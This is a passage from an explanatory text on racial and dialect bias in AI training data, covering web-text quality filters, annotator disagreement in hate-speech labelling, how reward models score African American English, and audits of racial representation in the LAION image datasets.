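They also checked the model's judgements, and the findings weaken both results. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts. They found features of African American English in only 44.7% of texts to which the model gave a probability of 50 to 60%, and in 23.0% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of rappers such as Lil Wayne, so an unknown part of the 42% was spam that had little to do with dialect. The direction of the effect is probably still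 right, because a separate program that looks for grammatical constructions, such as "he at home" without a verb, found that all 17 of the constructions it covers became rarer after the blocklist.

Dropping the list would not have solved the shortage, because African American English made up only 0.11% of the version without it. That figure does not measure the share of Black authors, because many Black Americans do not speak the dialect, and those who do usually write job applications, news reports and scientific papers in mainstream English.

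The surviving text is also an odd sample of the dialect. About 12% of the pages identified as African American English overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The readers judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-written, and some came from companies imitating Black speech to sell things. The readers considered 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a model to generate, but they agreed so little on which ones (a kappa of 0.19) that the figure deserves little weight.

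### Classifiers that score quality

For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier to judge whole pages. Its engineers trained the classifier to distinguish the prized collections from random Common Crawl pages, then gave every other web page a score s between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the prized ones. They kept some low-scoring pages at random to preserve variety. Under the formula in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the chance of keeping a page was

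$$P(\text{keep}) = (2-s)^{-9}$$

A page with a score of 0.99 has a 91% chance of being kept, while a page with a score of 0.5 has a 2.6% chance.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier to find out whose writing it scored highest. They used 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers because these provided amateur writing from many places whose wealth and population could be looked up. A profile of a graduating student, with advice to drink coffee and hand in homework, scored 0.001, while an article about the American football player Colin Kaepernick and his Nike advertisement scored 0.99.

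They averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and used regression to separate the effects of the schools' surroundings. Scores were higher where more adults had degrees, homes cost more and fewer people lived in the countryside, and larger schools also scored higher. Each effect is modest (doubling the local home value went with a rise of 1 percentage point), but together they can add up. A school of 2,000 students in a wholly urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, has a predicted score about 11 points higher than an otherwise similar school of 250 students in a county that is 60% rural, where 20% have degrees and homes cost $100,000. GPT-3's formula magnifies such a difference at the low end of the scale, where an article that scores 0.41 has a 1.5% chance of being kept, nearly twice the 0.8% chance of one that scores 0.30.

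The measured characteristics explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject matter has much larger effects. Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that did not.

The study does not show a direct preference by race. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school to their analysis, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. But this analysis compares schools with similar wealth, education and location, and American schools are so segregated that these factors often correlate with race. A filter that favours rich suburbs can therefore favour white writers without responding to anything specific to race. Students also tend to write newspaper articles in mainstream English, so the test provides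 little evidence about dialect.

The team compared the filter's scores with human judgements of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and one that called COVID-19 a "so-called 'pandemic'" scored 0.98. Among 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was only 0.12. The scores depended far more on the essay question, averaging 0.74 for essays about whether advertisements exaggerate and 0.05 for those about travelling with a tour guide. Poems and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes tended to score lower than amateur fan fiction.

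The classifier detects the subjects and style of news and encyclopedia articles. This makes it useful for rejecting boilerplate, which has neither, but poor at choosing between two pages that both contain genuine writing.

### FineWeb, Dolma and DCLM

Newer open collections define quality in other ways. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, relies mainly on rules about length and repetition and on a classifier for toxic language. Hugging Face's FineWeb also uses rules, while its subset FineWeb-Edu keeps pages rated as educational by a classifier that was trained on a language model's ratings. DCLM uses a classifier trained to find text resembling answers to instructions and popular explanations on Reddit. Deas and colleagues measured how much of each collection the dialect model labelled as African American English.

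| Collection | Main quality filter | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Light, since users add their own | 0.18% |
| Dolma | Rules and a toxicity classifier | 0.12% |
| FineWeb | Rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Classifier for helpful explanations | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier for educational value | 0.0009% |

The pattern suggests that stricter filters remove more of the dialect, but the collections also differ in their sources. For a fairer comparison, Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on equal numbers of African American and mainstream English texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American texts lower average scores. The size of the harm is unclear because the team reported differences in average scores rather than how many texts each filter would discard at its usual threshold.

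Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, so favoring encyclopedic writing does not always count against these texts. This may be because many of the texts are about musicians, whom Wikipedia covers at length. In a second test, most filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation higher than tweets or lyrics. These transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects the dialect's share of the data more than the filters do.

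Filters and sources also affect which institutions' writing represents a language in a dataset. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counted pages from state media in FineWeb-2, Hugging Face's collection for languages other than English. They made up 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 6.8% in Khmer, but 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The Russian and Chinese governments publish a lot, but so many other people write in those languages that state media is a small part of the total. Uyghur is mostly spoken in a region of China where the government tightly controls publishing, so adding more of the available pages could give the official view more weight.

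### Cultural defaults in trained models

A model that has seen mostly Western text may treat Western habits as normal even when someone writes to it in another language. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, tested 16 language models in Arabic. They took 628 sentences that people had written, removed a name, food, drink or other cultural item from each, and checked whether the models preferred an Arab or a Western replacement. The models often preferred the Western one even when the context made it inappropriate, for example in a sentence about going for a drink after evening prayers. Models trained only on Arabic did this too, so a shortage of Arabic text cannot fully explain the results. In stories the models wrote, characters with Arab names were more often poor and traditional than those with Western names.

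Most of this evidence concerns model outputs, but Naous and colleagues also examined six collections of Arabic text. They concluded that Arabic Wikipedia and similar sources may be poorly suited to building models that represent Arab culture well. Much of Arabic Wikipedia covers foreign people and places, which could plausibly explain why models trained only on Arabic still had Western defaults. Proving this would require training otherwise identical models with and without Arabic Wikipedia.

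Mohammad Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, studied only outputs. They asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs and values, and compared its answers with those of people in many countries. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in Western, rich and democratic societies. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers tended to resemble GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). Training text is an obvious possible cause, but companies also adjust their models after basic training to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. Surveying the finished model cannot separate the two influences. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their figures do not show how strong these defaults are today.

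Dodge and colleagues examined ethnic bias in both a model and its training data. They gave UnifiedQA, a version of T5, 294,000 questions, each describing people from two ethnic groups and asking which one had some good or bad trait. Of the 15 groups, "Jewish" was among those the model linked most often with good traits, and "Arab" was among those it linked most often with bad ones. In C4, the dataset T5 was trained on, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This 7.5-point gap shrank to 4.5 points in New York Times articles and disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster.

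The model was biased in the same direction as the dataset, but Dodge and colleagues stress that they did not show that the dataset's bias caused the model's. UnifiedQA was further trained on other data, and a paragraph about a war contains many negative words even if it doesn't blame the people it names.

More recent evidence links training data to language ability rather than to cultural assumptions. In 2026 Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. The disadvantage of rare languages has shrunk with successive models. Languages with more web pages also receive more attention from AI companies, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of the pages.

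### What filtering gains and costs

Model developers argue that quality filters produce better models, and there is good evidence for this. In 2024, FineWeb's creators compared models trained on equal amounts of text. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the one trained on ordinary FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. These gains help everyone who asks a model about science, including speakers of African American English.

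The same filter cut the measured share of that dialect by a factor of about thirty. None of these studies tested whether the resulting model understood the dialect's speakers less well. Standard exams would not detect such a loss, because their questions are in mainstream English. They may also overstate the filter's general benefit, since selecting educational pages naturally helps with school questions. ImageNet scores also did not reflect the drawbacks of English-only image captions.

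More filtering does not always improve a model, even by its builders' own measures. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Leo Gao in which filtering aggressively with a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at a range of tasks. DCLM's builders compared several sets of reference texts and got better results with instructions and Reddit explanations than with a mixture modelled on GPT-3's. Edited standard English is therefore not the best available marker of quality, even for someone who cares only about average scores.

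Keeping more text in a dialect is risky because much of such text on the web is lyrics, imitations and insults. Deas and colleagues also cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A developer might therefore collect natural conversations, with the speakers' consent, and use them to train a model to interpret the dialect but not to imitate it in replies.

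## Choosing annotators and the labels they give

Classifiers for toxic language, like the one that filters Dolma, learn from posts that people have labelled. Builders of such datasets usually assume that each post has one correct label, which any careful annotator will find. That assumption works for ImageNet's pictures of Burmese cats, since each animal either is one or is not, even though annotators needed extra votes to recognise them. It is less safe for insults, because the same word can be abuse from a stranger and a greeting from a friend.

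### How labelling is organised

Many dataset builders recruit through websites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, so their annotators are whoever uses those sites. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States are concentrated in Europe and North America. To collect opinions from elsewhere, they had to set quotas in 33 national studies. They paid £9 an hour, whereas Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which rewards speed.

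Some dataset builders give annotators a detailed definition of toxic speech and want them all to apply it, while others ask annotators whether they personally find a post offensive. The answers to these different questions often end up under the same column heading.

To catch careless work, builders mix in test questions whose answers they have fixed in advance, and drop people who miss too many. This does no harm when the task is labelling pictures of cats. When the task is labelling insults, the builder's own reading becomes the standard, and an annotator who correctly recognises a friendly greeting in African American English could be dropped because the builder read it as an insult. Other builders look for suspicious behaviour instead. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the safety of chatbot conversations and removed 19 of them, for reasons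 such as working too fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 17 to 21% of the raters in each of the Black, white, Asian and multiracial groups and none of the Latino raters, so the check did not single out Black raters, though the groups were small.

Most projects collect three to five labels per item and keep the most common one.

### What a majority vote discards

Suppose that 20% of annotators speak African American English and always label a certain greeting harmless, while the other 80% always label it offensive. If the builder assigns three annotators at random to each post, "harmless" wins only when at least two of them speak the dialect. The probability is

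$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The speakers make up a fifth of the annotators but decide about a tenth of the labels. With five annotators per post they decide 5.8%, and with a hundred practically none. Adding annotators helps when disagreements come from carelessness, but here both groups are consistent, so it only reduces the share of labels the smaller group decides. If the builder publishes only the winning label, users of the dataset can't tell that a fifth of the annotators disagreed every time.

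### Dialect and hate-speech labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two popular collections of labelled tweets. The first, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets drawn from a Twitter search for terms in an online list of hate speech. At least three paid workers sorted each tweet into "hate speech", "offensive" or neither. The second, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets. Five workers labelled each one "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or none of these.

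Neither collection records the race of the people who wrote the tweets, so Sap and colleagues used Blodgett's dialect model to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English. That probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at 0.36 with "abusive" in the second. Its correlations with the labels for hate were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14. Annotators therefore tended to treat the dialect as rude rather than hateful.

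This does not prove that the labels were wrong, since the fault could lie in the search instead, or in both. The search terms probably brought in many tweets with words that Black speakers use among themselves without offence, so the 2017 collection was an unrepresentative sample of the dialect before anyone labelled it.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. The table shows how often each classifier gave a label to tweets that the annotators had labelled differently.

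| Wrongly assigned label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (2017 data) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (2018 data) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| None (2017 data) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| None (2018 data) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were about five times as likely to flag an inoffensive tweet if it was in African American English, and about seven times as likely to miss an offensive one if it was in white-aligned English. These rates are measured against the annotators' labels, so they don't include any mistakes the annotators made.

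Comparing overall accuracy would have missed the problem, because annotators had labelled almost all the tweets in African American English offensive, and a classifier that calls nearly everything offensive scores well on such data. The 2017 classifier was right about 94.3% of these tweets and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones, which looks like a bias in the dialect's favour. It was wrong about 46.3% of the dialect tweets not labelled offensive but only 5.7% of all the dialect tweets, so at most about one in eight can have lacked that label.

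On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the 2017 classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Dialect is only a rough guide to race, so Sap and colleagues also used tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white ones. Calling these gaps bias assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, which Sap and colleagues acknowledged but did not test.

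Their experiment with annotators gives more direct evidence about the labels. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and gathered five new judgements of each under three conditions, with different workers for each condition. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group called tweets in African American English offensive.

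| Information given | Offensive to the annotator | Offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Adding a line of information reduced the number of "offensive to anyone" labels by between a fifth and a third. For the annotators' own reactions, only the effect of race was statistically significant. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three-quarters of the annotators were white. Even so, annotators labeled the same text differently depending on what they knew about it, so care alone does not determine the label. Someone who believes each text has a single correct label could reply that annotators without the extra line lacked relevant facts, but this reply succeeds only if well-informed annotators agree with one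 another.

### Five datasets and their annotators

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) ran a similar test on five Twitter datasets in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset and applied it to samples from two groups of tweets, 1.1 million by users whose language resembled that of Black neighbourhoods and 14.5 million by users whose language resembled that of white neighbourhoods. The table gives the most common negative label in each dataset.

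| Who labelled the data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| The dataset's two creators | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| The research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The confirmation is only partly independent, because the crowdworkers' datasets are the two that Sap and colleagues used, and both teams relied on the same dialect model. The other three datasets add new evidence. Their annotators were researchers and activists with a particular interest in prejudice, and the classifiers still flagged Black-aligned tweets more often. The US crowdworkers were told to judge the whole tweet in context and not to react to single words. The one clear exception was the "racism" label in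 the creators' dataset, which its classifier gave to Black-aligned tweets half as often, but it gave that label to almost no tweets.

Vocabulary explains some of the gap. A form of the N-word appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same offensive word, the difference usually shrank but did not disappear.

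### Annotators' race and beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether the problem is simply that too many annotators are white, in which case hiring more Black annotators would solve it. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five merely contained swear words.

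Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive, averaging 3.85 out of 5 against 3.59. Annotators' beliefs mattered much more than their race. The team measured racist beliefs with an established questionnaire covering resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in those ratings. They were also more likely to rate the harmless dialect posts as racist, but that correlation was only 0.09.

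In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post. This time conservatives rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist, while the annotators' race again made no difference. So annotators' beliefs can change which posts are labeled racist, but neither beliefs nor race explains much of the bias against the dialect. Not knowing the dialect may be a better explanation, but the annotators were not asked whether they spoke it.

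The same paper compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of people low in racist beliefs (0.17). The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the paper presents it as a pilot result.

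The DICES conversations show how much disagreement a small panel misses. After the removals, 104 raters judged each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. An in-house safety expert had already judged the same conversations, and other experts had checked the results. The expert's label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of cases, mostly because the expert called a conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. Both may be right, since the expert can judge whether a conversation breaks the company's rules and the raters can judge whether it bothers them. Some racial groups also agreed among themselves more than others did, but their ranking depended on how agreement was measured. Aroyo and colleagues warn that they cannot yet fully separate sincere disagreement from mistakes and badly designed questions.

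### Preference labels for chatbots

Chatbot developers collect a different kind of label. After a language model's basic training, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

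$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting reward model scores A higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. The size of this gap reflects the share of annotators who preferred B. But a chatbot trained to produce high-scoring answers will lean towards A for everyone, including the people who consistently prefer B, so the effect resembles that of a majority vote.

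Developers seldom publish much about who made the choices. Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset partly to find out how much the choosers' identity matters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each person wrote an opening prompt, rated answers from up to four unnamed models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with their favourite.

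The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States. Part of this is noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. People in different regions also chose different topics. But people still disagreed even when they had written practically the same prompt, such as one asking whether God exists.

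Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a panel of 100 people choose one model for everyone. Compared with the models chosen by representative panels, those chosen by all-white American panels suited the whole American sample at least as well but suited non-white participants less well. An average over the whole population would hide that loss. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice out of four. PRISM covers only English speakers and still leans white, Western and educated, so it probably understates how much people's preferences vary.

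### How reward models score dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used a program to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after this change, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model ranked a refusal higher, but it ranked the answer that revealed the PIN higher when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

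All the models also scored mainstream answers higher than the same answers in dialect, even when the prompt was in dialect. The models might have been penalising awkward writing in the program's output, since linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated the naturalness of similar text at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, the preference largely vanished, with six models favouring mainstream English, nine favouring the dialect and two favouring neither. This result is also inconclusive, because those texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models are rarely given.

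A follow-up, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found no consistent penalty for questions in dialect. Elle gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and in the dialect, always followed by the same correct answer. Eight models showed a significant difference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher with mainstream English for algorithm problems and with the dialect for logic and planning, and all the effects were small. Elle changed only the question, while Mire and colleagues changed the answers too. Together, the results suggest that reward models are less reliable when the text is in dialect, but there is no good evidence that they consistently give lower scores because a question is asked in it.

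*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion polls. When income groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the rankings were similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. For ethnic groups, the average was only 0.30. Prompting a model to take a particular group's point of view did not reliably correct its leanings.

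### Health spending as a label for illness

A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The best-measured case is the American program, described earlier, that used the cost of patients' care as a label for how ill they were. The dollar figures could be copied from bills without any annotator's judgment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that such models predict cost equally well for Black and white patients, so testing them against the label would not have revealed the bias. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared patients' actual health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of places in the extra-care program from 17.7% to 46.5%. The builders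 could instead have used a label such as the number of active chronic conditions, which was available in the same kind of records.

### Options for builders

Recruiting from the affected group makes most sense when the label depends on knowledge that outsiders lack. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, where students looked for harmful output from image generators. Lecturers supervised the students and checked their labels, and the universities received enough to pay each person $120 to $150 on average. Some participants in Nigeria flagged a picture of a cat's eye because of a local association between cats and witchcraft, which annotators from elsewhere would probably miss. The work can be distressing, and about 39% of the students in Punjab used the counsellor the project provided.

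Evidence is mixed on whether recruiting different annotators changes hate-speech labels. Aroyo and colleagues cite research by Nitesh Goyal's team in which African American raters judged toxicity differently from raters outside the groups studied, and models trained on the two sets of labels behaved differently. *Annotators with Attitudes* found no such difference for posts in African American English. A dataset builder who wants to know whether a phrase in the dialect is an insult should recruit people who speak the dialect, rather than assume that every Black annotator does. Telling existing annotators when a post appears to be in the dialect is cheaper and has experimental support, but it depends on software that often misidentifies the dialect.

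Keeping the disagreement means publishing every vote, ideally with some information about who cast it. In the invented example, the file would show that a fifth of annotators found the greeting harmless, and a user could decide what to do about it. The amount of annotation work depends on how many votes the builder wants for each item. DICES used 36,400 judgements for 350 conversations, enough to give three votes each to more than 12,000 conversations. Detailed records can also expose annotators' identities, particularly in small groups.

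A builder who has kept each annotator's labels can also train a model to predict them separately. Aida Davani and colleagues did this with one shared network and a separate output for each annotator. Aroyo and colleagues report that this improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. The method needs many labels from each person, and it cannot represent a group the builder never recruited. A moderation system must still remove a post or leave it up, so someone has to decide whose predicted labels count. For a greeting between two speakers of African American English, there is a good case for giving more weight to annotators who speak it.

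## Auditing a finished dataset for racial bias

An audit systematically measures what a dataset contains, or how a model trained on it behaves, broken down by group. To audit an image dataset for racial bias, the auditor states a reference population, draws a sample, detects the people in it, assigns each person to a group and counts the people in each group. The auditor then records which words and roles appear with each group, and checks the automatic labels against human ones. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues left out the human check in their audit of LAION-5B, but Girrbach and colleagues included one, described earlier, in their audit of the smaller LAION-400M.

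### The reference population and the sample

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compare datasets with an equal split between racial groups. They acknowledge that this treats balance as desirable, although no single mix suits every use. The US population would be a better reference for software sold to American shops, and the world population for a general-purpose image generator. World figures are hard to find because most countries do not count people by the racial categories that American software uses.

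LAION publishes only the web addresses of its images, so an auditor has to download the images from the original sites. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tried 1,004,277 addresses, half from the English part of the dataset and half from the multilingual part, and obtained 464,161 images. The missing 54% could bias the result if, for example, websites in poorer countries disappear sooner. Girrbach and colleagues had less of this problem because they used a copy of LAION-400M from September 2022, when about 91% of the images were still online.

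### Detecting people and assigning groups

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used face-detection software and discarded any face smaller than 48 by 48 pixels, which left 79,902 faces. Girrbach and colleagues detected whole people, including those with their backs turned. Their software drew a box around each person, and they dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because below that size the software's labels no longer reliably matched human judgements, even for gender. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

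A detector that overlooked dark-skinned people would distort the count before anyone assigned a race. Girrbach and colleagues tested their detector on two other collections with demographic labels and found only small differences, with slightly better results for White people in one and for people with darker skin in the other. In a manual check of 200 LAION images, the software had put a box around something that was not a person in 10% of them and had missed someone in 7.5%.

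The two teams also assigned groups differently. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used FairFace and DeepFace, which assigned a race to every face. Girrbach and colleagues trained a classifier that could label a box "unclear", and it did so for more than half of the boxes.

### What the counts show

| | LAION-5B | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 79,902 faces | 199.9 million boxes |
| Labelled White | 50–60% | about 28% |
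| Labelled unclear | not an option | over 50% |
| White share of those given a race | 50–60% | at least 56% |

The two White shares look very different as reported but roughly agree once the unclear cases are removed, even though the audits covered different datasets and used different software. If exactly half of the boxes in LAION-400M were unclear, White people would make up 28/50, or 56%, of the rest. If 53% were unclear, they would make up 60%.

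Removing the unclear cases assumes that they have the same racial make-up as the rest. If none of them were White, the White share of LAION-400M would be 28%, and if all of them were, it would be at least 78%. In tests, the classifier labeled White people "unclear" more often than people from other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues think the true White share is probably higher than they measured. But they also found signs that the classifier may use "unclear" too often for Black people, which would tend to make the measured White share too high.

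White people were about four times as numerous as Black people, the next largest group. Black people would then make up about 14% of those given a race, close to their share of the US population. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people each made up a small fraction.

The multilingual part of LAION-5B was only slightly more diverse than the English part. The language of the captions strongly affects which countries appear, but many of the other languages are European. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an audit of hateful captions, reports that Spanish, Portuguese and Italian account for about a sixth of the multilingual part.

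### Three measures of association

A group can make up a large share of a dataset and still appear mostly in pictures of war. In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 pictures, each showing either a Middle Eastern or a White person, and 20 of the captions contain a word about crime.

| | Crime word | No crime word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| White | 14 | 886 | 900 |
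| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Relative change compares a group's share of the pictures with crime words to its share of all pictures. If $P(g)$ is the group's overall share and $P(g \mid w)$ is its share of the pictures with crime words, then

$$\Delta = \frac{P(g \mid w) - P(g)}{P(g)}$$

Pictures of Middle Eastern people make up 10% of all the pictures and 30% of those with crime words, so the relative change is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 2, or +200%. For White people it is (0.70 − 0.90) / 0.90, or −22%.

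Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the group and the word occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(g,w) = \ln\frac{P(g,w)}{P(g)\,P(w)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln(0.006 / (0.10 × 0.02)) = ln 3, or 1.10, for Middle Eastern people and −0.25 for White people. A value of 0 means no association. PMI equals ln(1 + Δ), where Δ is the relative change, so the two measures give the same information on different scales.

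Ducher's Z is the measure, described earlier, that divides the excess by the largest excess possible:

$$Z = \frac{P(g,w) - P(g)P(w)}{\min[P(g),P(w)] - P(g)P(w)}$$

For Middle Eastern people this gives (0.006 − 0.002) / (0.02 − 0.002), or 0.22. When a group appears with the word less often than expected, the formula divides the shortfall by the largest possible shortfall. White people have 14 crime-word pictures instead of the expected 18, and the minimum is 0, so Z is −4/18, or −0.22.

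The +200% and the −22% describe the same four pictures, which one group has in excess and the other lacks. Relative change makes the effect look much larger for the small group. Larger groups also have less room to increase, so a group that makes up 90% of the pictures can rise by at most 11%. Small groups' figures are less stable too. If one of the 14 White people were Middle Eastern instead, and the overall totals stayed the same, +200% would become +250%.

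To limit this problem, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues left out groups that made up less than 1% of the faces. They also used a bootstrap, drawing new random samples from their own data 1,000 times and recalculating Z each time. Middle Eastern women appeared less often than the overall shares of women and of Middle Eastern people would predict, with a Z of −0.32 and a 95% interval from −0.34 to −0.30. This shortage appeared in both the FairFace and DeepFace labels. Black women were scarcer than expected in the DeepFace labels but slightly more common than expected in the FairFace labels. Chance in drawing the sample cannot explain this difference, because both programs labelled the same faces.

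### Crime words in captions

Girrbach and colleagues listed 63 words related to crime and found every LAION-400M caption that contained one. They then compared the racial make-up of the captioned pictures with that of the whole dataset, leaving out pictures where race was unclear or the people belonged to different groups.

| Perceived race or ethnicity | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
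| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

If White people make up about 55% of the pictures with a known race, they still make up about 43% of those with crime words, more than any other group. A picture of a Middle Eastern person is 3.06 times as likely as the average picture to have a crime word in its caption, and a picture of a White person is 0.78 times as likely. Crime words are therefore about four times as common with Middle Eastern people as with White people, and they are about twice as common with Black people as with White people.

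The list of crime-related words includes "terrorist" and "thug", but also "battery", "conviction" and "warrant", which often have nothing to do with crime. These ambiguous words probably make the differences look smaller, since there is no particular reason to expect a Middle Eastern person in an advertisement for a phone battery. A caption with the word "arrest" may also accompany a picture of the police officer, the victim or the defence lawyer. The results therefore show who appears in pictures captioned with these words, but not whether the captions call those people criminals.

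### How far news coverage explains the pattern

The captions in LAION-400M come from web pages that Common Crawl collected between 2014 and 2021, years that included the Syrian civil war and the rise of Islamic State. News sites publish many photographs with English captions, so their reporting of these events is a likely source of the association with Middle Eastern people.

Girrbach and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They had an AI model write a new description of each person, then looked for the topics most closely tied to each group. These included firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers for White women. The topic matching was imprecise. It linked Southeast Asian people to the programming language Java, presumably because of the Indonesian island, and Black women to volcanic eruptions, which the team could not explain.

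The new descriptions contained crime words about twice as often for Middle Eastern people as for White people, even though the team had told the model to be objective. The wording of the original captions therefore cannot explain the whole difference. Either the pictures differ, as the news explanation predicts, or the model is biased. Girrbach and colleagues could not fully separate these two causes.

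A shortage of ordinary pictures may matter as much as the amount of news. An Egyptian family's holiday photographs probably have Arabic captions or none, so they are unlikely to enter a dataset of mostly English captions. White people appear in so many advertisements, stock photographs and wedding albums that crime reports make up only a small part of the pictures of them. If so, the association would be strong even if every news caption were accurate and fair.

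The race classifier may also have exaggerated it. Girrbach and colleagues found its training pictures by searching captions for words such as "Iraq" and "Syria". If many of those pictures showed soldiers, the classifier may have learned to treat a uniform or a rifle as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern. They did not test this, but noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing.

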